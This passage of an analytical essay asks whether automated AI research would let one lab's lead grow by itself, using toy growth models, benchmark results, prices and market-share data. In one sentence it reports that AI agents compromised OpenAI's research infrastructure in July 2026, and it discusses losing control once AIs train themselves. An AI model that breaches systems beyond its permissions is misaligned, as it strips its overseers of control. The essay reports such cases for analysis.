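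In 2024 he rejected the idea of AGI itself, but he now rejects only a much narrower claim. A system that outperforms people in many fields, including research, comes close to what several of his rivals call AGI. He may have changed his mind because the models improved. Investors who provide billions to train larger models also want to hear that those models will be valuable.

He also became more willing to discuss safety, at least for products that Mistral sells. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed to meet its safety standards, he told CNBC that the American debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". But he also said AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that companies need systems to contain them. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had no plans to slow down and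 called the American lead "not extremely large".

On 8 October Arthur Mensch told France Inter that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching the American giants (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). According to Rakt's *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude* (2026), he expected Mistral to match OpenAI's results in mathematics soon. Six weeks later a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which gave Mistral a harder result to match.

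The proof counts against Mensch's view that problems need specialised systems. Claude, a general-purpose model that companies also use to write software, helped solve one of the most specialised problems in the world. Mensch's argument about businesses holds up better, because a manufacturer's problems often depend on data that no outside lab has, whereas a proof needs no confidential factory records and can be checked by a computer. Mistral trails the leading labs and offers customers independence from them, so it benefits if customers care more about control and customization than about the strongest model.

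Yann LeCun remained sceptical about language models after the proof. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is based in Paris and aims to build systems with the abilities he thinks those models lack. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments wanted a frontier AI company that was neither American nor Chinese, which is close to Mistral's sales pitch. When Musk wrote on 22 November that the singularity had begun, LeCun replied that AI still can't do physical tasks that children learn naturally, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*.

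LeCun's objection matters a great deal for robots, nursing and building work, but less for AI research, which is largely mathematics, programming and experiments on computers. A model might be able to design its successor even if it can't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

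## Would a lead in automated AI research grow by itself?

If a model can design its successor, the lab with the best model may also be the first to get the next one. This is the main argument that a lab could build AGI first and then stay ahead. It has four steps:

1. A better AI does more of the work of AI research, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results.
2. The lab's research speeds up.
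3. Its next model arrives sooner and is better at research again.
4. The lab goes through this loop before its rivals do, so the gap between them widens.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a lab whose research speeds up will pull further ahead of its rivals. The rivals also use AI to do research, so a lab could speed up every year without widening its lead.

### What the leaders expect

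OpenAI has published the most detailed timetable. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that within a few years AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress". They thought AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

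Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". This implies that a lab which neglects automated research will fall behind, but several labs that all pursue it could stay level. Zuckerberg argued much the same in August. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, so he was pursuing recursive self-improvement while hoping that labs would slow down.

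At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei called AI's progress in coding and research the "key driver" of how fast things would move, according to a transcript on Versolexis. A month later Patel asked him why, if each model helps to build the next, the leading labs were "just shifting around the podium every few months". Amodei replied that the advantage was growing gradually, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. He estimated that coding models sped up overall progress by 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier, which had been too little to matter. He expected the effect to snowball. He added that some rivals were using Anthropic's models internally and that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at preventing it.

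By Amodei's own figures, a lead would grow by itself, but slowly. In a year, a lab with a 20 percent speed-up does work that would have taken 14.4 months without it. A rival whose tools are six months behind gets a 5 percent speed-up and does 12.6 months' worth, so the leader gains 1.8 months. If the rival uses the leader's coding model and gets a 15 percent speed-up, the leader gains only about 18 days. What had happened by February 2026 is consistent with his explanation, but also with the possibility that no lasting lead will form while rivals can use the same tools.

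Hassabis has also said that self-improvement might widen a slight lead. Zuckerberg was more cautious at first. In July 2025 he described the self-improvement of Meta's systems as "slow for now, but undeniable", and a year later he wrote about a hundredfold gain.

Musk has the shortest timetable. According to TeamDay's *Elon Musk*, he said at the 2026 Abundance Summit that each AI model was already building the next "to a large degree", and that the process might become fully automated by the end of the year and no later than 2027. Asked whether a hard takeoff would follow, he answered, "We're in the hard takeoff. Right now." His evidence was that he kept going to sleep after one breakthrough and waking up to another, which describes fast progress but not a sudden jump to superintelligence.

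Musk also admitted at the summit that Grok was behind on coding. In February he had told xAI's staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). But if better coding models speed up research, the labs that have them are moving faster than xAI. xAI can overtake them only if something else, such as building data centres quickly, matters more.

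Two of Amodei's co-founders have talked mostly about control. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December 2025 humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves, according to The Guardian's *Ultimate risk: AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*. Futurism reports that he called this "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do", because "you don't really know" what the AIs are doing once no people are involved.

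In May 2026, Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, put the chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). He gave 30 percent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself. Clark based his forecast mainly on public papers and products from many companies. If this public evidence is a good guide, several labs could automate their research at about the same time.

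### Two labs, three months apart

A simple model shows when a lead grows. Let C be a lab's ability to do AI research, and suppose two labs follow the same path, one three months behind the other.

If two labs' abilities both double every six months, a lab that is three months ahead is 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the other. That ratio stays constant, so exponential progress alone doesn't widen the lead in relative terms, even if AI does all the research.

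The ratio between the labs' abilities grows if percentage growth rises with ability. For example, if a lab's ability C follows dC/dt = C², a lab with twice the ability improves four times as fast, or twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution is C = 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite ability. If the leader is 12 months from its T and the follower is 15 months from its own, their abilities are 1/12 and 1/15, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. When the leader has three months left, the follower has six, and the ratio is 2. When the leader has one month left, the ratio is 4.

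Yet the follower stays three months behind. The ratio grows only because each lab improves more and more in three months. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the growth must eventually slow, and if both labs then level off, the follower reaches the same level three months after the leader. The lead therefore lasts only if the leader uses those three months to stop the follower from catching up. To do that, it would need something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, or a quick way to turn better AI into customers and chips that the follower can't get.

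The lead in time can also grow if the labs aren't on the same path. For example, a leader that earns more from its better model can buy more computing power, which was one way to justify Anthropic's 2023 pitch. A lead that grows this way depends on sales as well as the research loop.

### When the follower can copy

Followers also learn by copying the leader. Let L be the leader's ability and F the follower's, and suppose that copying closes the gap at a rate of k a month, where k = 0.1 means 10 percent. The follower's ability then grows at the rate dF/dt = F² + k(L − F). Copying does not change the leader's growth.

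| Months left before the leader's T | Leader's ability relative to the follower's, no copying | Copying at 10% a month | Copying at 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 1.08 |

The ratio widens only while F is greater than k, meaning that the follower's own research improves its ability by a larger percentage each month than the share of the gap it closes by copying. If copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month, the ratio stays nearly steady for the first half of the year, then widens as growth accelerates. At 30 percent, copying almost eliminates the lead, which starts to widen again only in the last few months.

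With ordinary exponential growth, copying the leader always narrows the lead. A lead of 1.41 to 1 falls to about 1.10 to 1 after a year of copying at 10 percent a month.

The result depends heavily on k, which may change as AI improves. Better AI could help a follower work out how a rival built its model by studying the model's answers, which would raise k. A leader that stopped releasing its best models would lower k when growth was fastest. Nadella's "winner's curse", in which a rival copies a model before its builder recovers the cost, also depends on copying staying quick.

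### What could slow the loop

The equation dC/dt = C² assumes that each doubling of ability takes the same amount of research. In practice the easy improvements may run out. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and each doubling lets the lab research twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months, and progress accelerates. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling takes six months, and a three-month lead keeps the leader 1.41 times as capable as its rival. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take nine and 13.5 months, and by then a three-month lead makes the leader only about 1.17 times as capable.

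Tasks that AI can't speed up also limit the loop, because the slowest parts of a process cap its overall speed, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes 40 percent of the time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60 percent remains, so the whole process is only about 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced so much code with Claude that human review became a new bottleneck.

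Computing power may be the most important limit, because an AI doing research still needs chips to test its ideas. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and Pachocki thinks important new algorithms tend to come from labs with a lot of it. Anthropic wrote that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly the AI found ways to use it better.

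A shortage of chips slows every lab, but some more than others. Suppose one lab's AI gets 50 percent more out of each chip, but a rival has twice as many chips. The rival's research is then a third faster. A shortage would therefore favour Google or Meta over a lab that has a slightly better model but has to rent its data centres.

The loop could also run out of ideas. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ones yet, but he thinks it may not need to, because breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, automated engineering could produce a lot of progress by itself. Otherwise, progress would stall until someone, possibly outside the leading lab, had the next big idea.

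Errors may build up too. Clark gives the example of an alignment method that is 99.9 percent accurate. Its accuracy would fall to about 95 percent after 50 generations of AI building AI, and to about 61 percent after 500. The fastest lab would reach the later generations first, so it would also have the most reason to stop and check.

### Leaks, hiring and government action

Knowledge often leaves a lab with its staff, as it did when Meta recruited from its rivals in 2025. Automated research could make such hiring less useful, because a person who leaves may not fully understand methods that an AI found. But it would make theft more useful, because a stolen model can do the work of a whole research staff if the thief has the chips to run it.

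Training on a rival's outputs works only if the rival lets outsiders see them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki says the main reason was to help OpenAI monitor its models, and preventing distillation was a secondary one. A lab that kept its best model only for internal research would leave rivals none of that model's outputs to train on. But it would also give up the income from selling the model, so it would need another way to pay for chips.

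Governments could interrupt the loop by restricting chips, requiring tests or ordering a lab to stop. The leading lab is likely to meet safety limits first because its models become dangerous first. OpenAI voluntarily interrupted some of its own training in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks.

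In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models further, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning on them fell by another 59 percent the following week. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this shift made up for about 85 percent of the drop. A restriction on one model may therefore slow a lab less than it appears to, although research on a weaker model may be less useful.

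Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab alone would mainly change which lab was in front. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify.

### Measuring AI as a researcher

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports back, so that programming skill doesn't hide poor scientific judgement. The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding model and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

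The study measured how much chip time it took to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts. The tasks varied so much that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary.

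The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A lab three months behind would have trailed in efficiency by a factor of 1.16 on the earlier trend, and would trail by a factor of 2 on the recent one. This fits the argument for a growing lead, but the comparison assumes that the follower stays three months behind and can't use the leader's model, and anyone could pay to use Opus 5.5.

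The models' final scores improved less dramatically. They doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reached good results much sooner, but the best results they could reach with 40 hours of chip time kept improving at the same rate. A lab that wants to stay ahead needs to find things its rivals haven't, so the final score may be the better guide to whether a lead would grow.

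Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 of the AI submissions for original ideas, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so this may show only that 40 hours on one chip is too little for a real invention. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

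Real research seldom comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. *TasteVal* also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Anthropic separately tested whether models share researchers' preferences between research proposals, using 92 pairs. It estimated that the researchers agreed with one another 77 percent of the time.

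Even so, the recent trend would make a large difference if it held at the frontier. Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's estimated probability that better research judgement alone would produce a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn called these results "naive extrapolations" because the results assume that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as in research on one chip.

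The labs' own measurements cover real work but are harder to check. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

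Anthropic also asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore be useful for catching mistakes long before it is ready to direct the research.

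OpenAI measured how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning.

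### Faster than before, or faster than rivals?

Measured speed-ups vary widely with what a lab counts. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, which the company also thought was somewhat high. A month earlier, Amodei had estimated a speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, but he was talking about earlier models and about progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. If a fifth of a process becomes four times as fast, the whole speeds up by only about 18 percent.

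Even a perfect measurement of one lab's speed would be little help in judging its lead, which also depends on when the other lab gets the same tools. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI makes research four times as fast. If both labs get the new tool on the same day, the follower can do the work that separates them in about three weeks. If the leader gets it three months earlier, it does a year's worth of work in that time while the follower does three months' worth. Measured at the old pace, the gap grows from three months of work to 12 months. The leading lab would measure the same fourfold speed-up in both cases.

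Researchers could find out whether a lead is growing by giving the same private tests to each lab's best internal model every few months, and recording both the difference in scores and how long each lab takes to match the leader. Released models are a poor substitute because labs hold back some of their strongest systems. According to Axios, OpenAI wants a law that would make AI companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI speeds up its work. Those disclosures would be much more useful for measuring the gap if every lab used the same tests.

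## Which of the predictions have events borne out?

Outsiders have to check most predictions against released models, prices and sales, because they can't compare the labs' best internal models. On that evidence, Musk's 2018 prediction about Google was wrong, and Nadella has so far been right to expect several winners. Nobody can yet test the larger claims about how much a lead would matter once AI does the research or becomes superintelligent.

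| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Position in December 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AI hardware gets ten times faster every year for four or five years, and AGI needs less than $10 billion of it | Wrong about speed, and probably too low on cost | For the cost: the first agreed AGI needs more than $10 billion of hardware |
| Musk | January 2018 | Without dramatic action, every lab except Google becomes irrelevant | Wrong | Two other labs now rank above Google |
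| Anthropic | April 2023 | Whoever trains the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead to catch in later cycles | Too early to score | An outsider matches the leaders in 2027 or 2028 |
| Mensch | April 2024 | He doesn't believe in AGI | Unsettled, but harder to defend than in 2024 | One general model does most office jobs as well as the staff |
| Altman | February 2025 | The cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | Right about the direction, and some recent falls were faster | The cheapest model at a fixed score costs half as much after a year, instead of a tenth |
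| Nadella | February 2025 | Several suppliers of models will win | Right so far | One lab takes most of the revenue for years while raising its prices |
| Musk | August 2025 | xAI will soon pass every lab except Google, and then Google | Not borne out so far | He gave no deadline, so only continued failure |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Three or four companies share the market | Roughly right so far | One company dominates, or a dozen sell equally good models |

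### The two oldest forecasts

Musk's 2018 forecast that OpenAI could matter only if it got "billions per year immediately" is the easiest to check. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and its $10 billion only after ChatGPT had come out. In November 2026, OpenAI had the second-ranked model, behind Anthropic and ahead of Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI therefore caught up with less money than Musk had thought necessary, and got it later.

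Sutskever expected faster hardware alone to provide a 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold improvement in four or five years. *Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models doubled about every six months. That is about 1,000-fold in five years, which is less than he expected even though it includes the effect of buying more chips.

His cost estimate is harder to judge because people disagree about whether AGI exists. *How Anthropic grew* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion by December 2025. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so the total doesn't show what one AGI would cost. Still, his estimate of $10 billion looks too low unless a model that labs have already trained counts as AGI.

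### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one score, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. At that rate, at least seven models must have held first place between the end of GPT-4's lead and the summer of 2026.

A new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading company, though. OpenAI beat its own best Epoch score three times between February and April 2026. Anthropic then did much the same on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 was first on 9 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was narrowly ahead of it by 24 July (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026), and Fable 5.1 led the ranking of 1 September. Opus 5.5 led on 27 October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then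 passed it, but Anthropic regained the lead in November with Fable 5.2. Anthropic led on most of these dates, although none of its models led for long.

The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In June, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 almost identical scores, while Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 about five points above the standard GPT-5.5.

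This pattern fits Nadella's forecast better than the idea of a lead that nobody can close. But customers could still buy mostly from one company if it released a better model every few months, before any rival overtook its last one.

### Harder tests, wider gaps

The October version of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each get a quarter of the weight. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60 percent of the weight now falls on tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for a lab to train its model on them. A score of 60 doesn't mean 60 percent of human ability, and scores from different versions can't be compared.

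The new version put the leader much further ahead of at least two rivals. In early September, models from six companies scored between 59 and 61 on the older index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). One of them, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, scored 60 when the leader had 66. On the October version, GLM-5.3 scored 32 and the leader 58. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 61 to 37, even at a higher setting (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*).

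Some of the apparent convergence among labs therefore came from the tests. Scores bunch together when most good models can answer most of the questions, and a lab can tune its model to questions it has seen. The September scores were not enough to show that models had become interchangeable.

In November Fable 5.2 scored 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Meta was well behind despite its enormous spending on data centres. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task, and the smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14, about a fiftieth of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol outscored Muse Wonder at a lower cost, with 57 for roughly $0.94 a task.

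These results bear on Anthropic's 2023 forecast but can't settle it, because the forecast was about the cycles after 2026. Labs could still catch up during 2026. A year after the disappointing Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark came fourth in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In September, xAI's Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model at the time, though it was five points behind Anthropic's. If the leading group is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the test is whether Meta, xAI or a Chinese lab can join it in 2027 or 2028.

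### Three months or 26 points behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

A three-month lag can mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve quickly. On the previous version of the index, the best open model was three points behind the leader. On the October version, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, and its developer had not yet published the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind and scored lower than Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5.

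The gap was especially wide in scientific research. In one test, agents carry out research tasks on a computer, and a task counts only if the result passes every check. GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 percent and the best downloadable model 13 percent. A follower that relied on open models to automate AI research would therefore be using much weaker tools.

Many customers don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mensch's "free layer" describes that part of the market well, but it fits much less well where customers will pay for slightly better performance.

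### Prices at a fixed level of ability

Testing Altman's claim that prices fall tenfold a year requires comparing models of equal ability. GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis tested on 3 September, scored 57 on the October index. GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same score on 17 November at about 15 percent of the cost per task. The cost therefore fell by about 85 percent in 75 days, while a tenfold annual fall would have cut it by about 38 percent.

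Meta's token prices fell even further, by about 90 percent. In September it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.3. Ten weeks later it charged $0.10 and $0.50 for Muse Ember, which scored one point lower than Spark 1.3 on the newer index. Cost per task is usually the better measure, because a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them.

Two large price cuts don't establish a yearly rate. A fair test would involve choosing a score in advance and recording each month, for several years, the price of the cheapest model that reached it, including months when the price didn't fall. Altman was clearly right about the direction, but his tenfold figure is best treated as rough.

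His claim also doesn't cover the price of the newest abilities, which has been rising. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 for a score 5.7 percent higher. On the October index, Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task at its highest setting, and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, more than any of the other 72 models for which the index gave a cost. A lab can still charge a lot for abilities that nobody else sells, even though customers can now get the best model of a few months ago very cheaply.

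### Who gets the customers and the money

Economists have found that the market has become less concentrated since ChatGPT came out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of services that run language models, puts OpenAI's market share at 65 percent in early 2023 and 34 percent three years later. DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. The concentration score, based on squared market shares, fell from 4,558, equivalent to about two companies of equal size, to 2,086, equivalent to about five.

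The study describes a concentration score of 2,086 as moderate, but that relies on an older American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The current threshold is 1,800, so the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest companies had 81 percent of the market, which is close to what Amodei described.

*Artificial Intelligence* gives a score of only about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. The largest company had 19 percent of usage there in July 2026. But people who choose a service built for switching models are probably more willing to switch than most. The score is also based on usage, which can differ greatly from revenue. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic and American companies' models 33 percent. If an American token cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, American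 companies would collect 83 percent of the money.

The labs' revenue is growing fast. Garfinkle reported that Anthropic expected its annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) to reach nearly $10 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic had told investors that the figure could reach $70 billion by 2028, but Cloutier and colleagues reported that it had already passed $65 billion by August 2026. In April, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues were so close that which was larger depended on a disputed accounting question.

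Anthropic's growth counts against the strongest version of Nadella's "winner's curse", in which a free copy quickly destroys the income from a leading model. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sixfold in eight months while good open models were spreading. But revenue isn't profit, and Cloutier and colleagues noted that commoditization would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins.

The labs' suppliers operate in markets that are much closer to winner-take-all than the labs' own, and the leading suppliers reached their positions without building an AGI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

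### How easily customers switch

OpenAI's share could be falling mostly because new customers chose a rival from the start, rather than because existing customers left. If a market triples in size and a company's share halves, its sales still grow by half.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains why existing customers may stay with a supplier. A company learns which instructions work with its supplier's model, where the model fails and how to check its answers. Some of that knowledge is useless with another model, so the company has to adjust its systems again if it switches. The paper calls this learning-based lock-in. Public tools and adapted models reduce it because they do some of the work in advance. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, though that number doesn't measure how many businesses use them.

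Averages can also hide a company's strong position in a particular kind of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, finds that a few commercial providers dominate programming, translation, and legal and health-related tasks. If one company had all the legal work and another had all the medical work, in markets of equal size, the combined score would be 5,000, but a hospital would have only one supplier. Nadella's forecast of several winners would then be right, but his reason, that buyers insist on a second supplier, would be wrong.

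### Few companies can pay

Several economic studies give reasons to expect the market to become more concentrated again. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that large companies get more out of computing power, data and talent, and can use the same model for many products. *Beyond Monoliths* points out that the cost of training a frontier model already excludes most organisations.

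*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that companies pass on only part of their training costs in higher prices and spread the rest over more users. A 10 percent increase in training costs was associated with a price increase of roughly 4 percent. A company with a billion users can spread these costs much more easily than a newcomer with a million. The market can therefore become more concentrated while prices fall, because low prices make it harder for a small company to recover its training costs.

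So far, the number of competitors has grown anyway. The market was also growing very quickly, which left room for newcomers, and investors were willing to fund years of losses. Nadella's forecast has not yet been tested in a year when funding was short.

### Does one general model do everything?

Mensch expressed disbelief in 2024 without giving a date, so his remark can't be tested against a deadline. General-purpose models have become much harder to dismiss since then. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-6 Astra solved 72 percent of a set of 40 research-level physics questions. The set excluded the 30 questions that seven leading models had answered correctly in every attempt.

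The same models are less reliable at some ordinary work. One of the index's tests has 132 tasks from real open-source software projects, scored by whether the person in charge of the project would accept the result. Opus 5.5 did best in October with 46 percent. The index gives no score for human programmers on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model is worse than people. No single model led all nine of the index's tests, and models from five companies, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, each led at least one.

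This gives some support to Mensch's later argument that different systems suit different jobs, but less to disbelief in AGI, since a model can be second-best at a job and still do it as well as a person.

### The models that nobody can buy

All of these measures leave out the labs' strongest systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis used one of these models. By this account, none of them is yet a superintelligence, which would far surpass people in virtually every field.

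Public rankings may therefore understate how far ahead the two companies are. If an open-weight model matches a closed one three months after the closed model's release, but the closed lab had already been using its model internally for, say, six months, the real gap is nine months. Competitors also can't train on the answers of a model they can't access, so the real gap may be harder to close than the public one.

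"Far more powerful" is insiders' description, though, and nobody has published a score for it. The report also describes two companies with such models, so it is evidence for a small leading group rather than a single winner. Outsiders can't tell which of the two is ahead or by how much.

Mills reports that some people in the industry want to keep the most capable models inside the labs permanently. The labs would sell products for business, science and mathematics instead of general access to the models. Market share in models would then be a poor measure of which lab was ahead, because the leader might earn most of its money from software or medicines.

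### What a contested market can't settle

Amodei's warning about a "runaway advantage" and Zuckerberg's about a hundredfold gain from self-improvement both concern what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help, so a market with several strong suppliers in 2026 does not refute them. In the simple model of two labs, a leader's advantage in ability can also stay small until the last few months and then grow very quickly. Close competition today is therefore to be expected whether or not the first superintelligence will take all.

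The two sides expect different things later. If labs automate nearly all of their research and the second lab still matches the leader's best internal model after about three months, a runaway advantage would look less likely. A delay that grew from three months to six and then to a year over successive generations would be evidence against Nadella's prediction, even if customers could still choose among several older models.

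Altman's remark about capturing the "light cone of all future value" is the hardest to test, because he hedged it and gave no date. It would be most clearly contradicted if several companies built superintelligence within months of one another and were still sharing the profits many years later.
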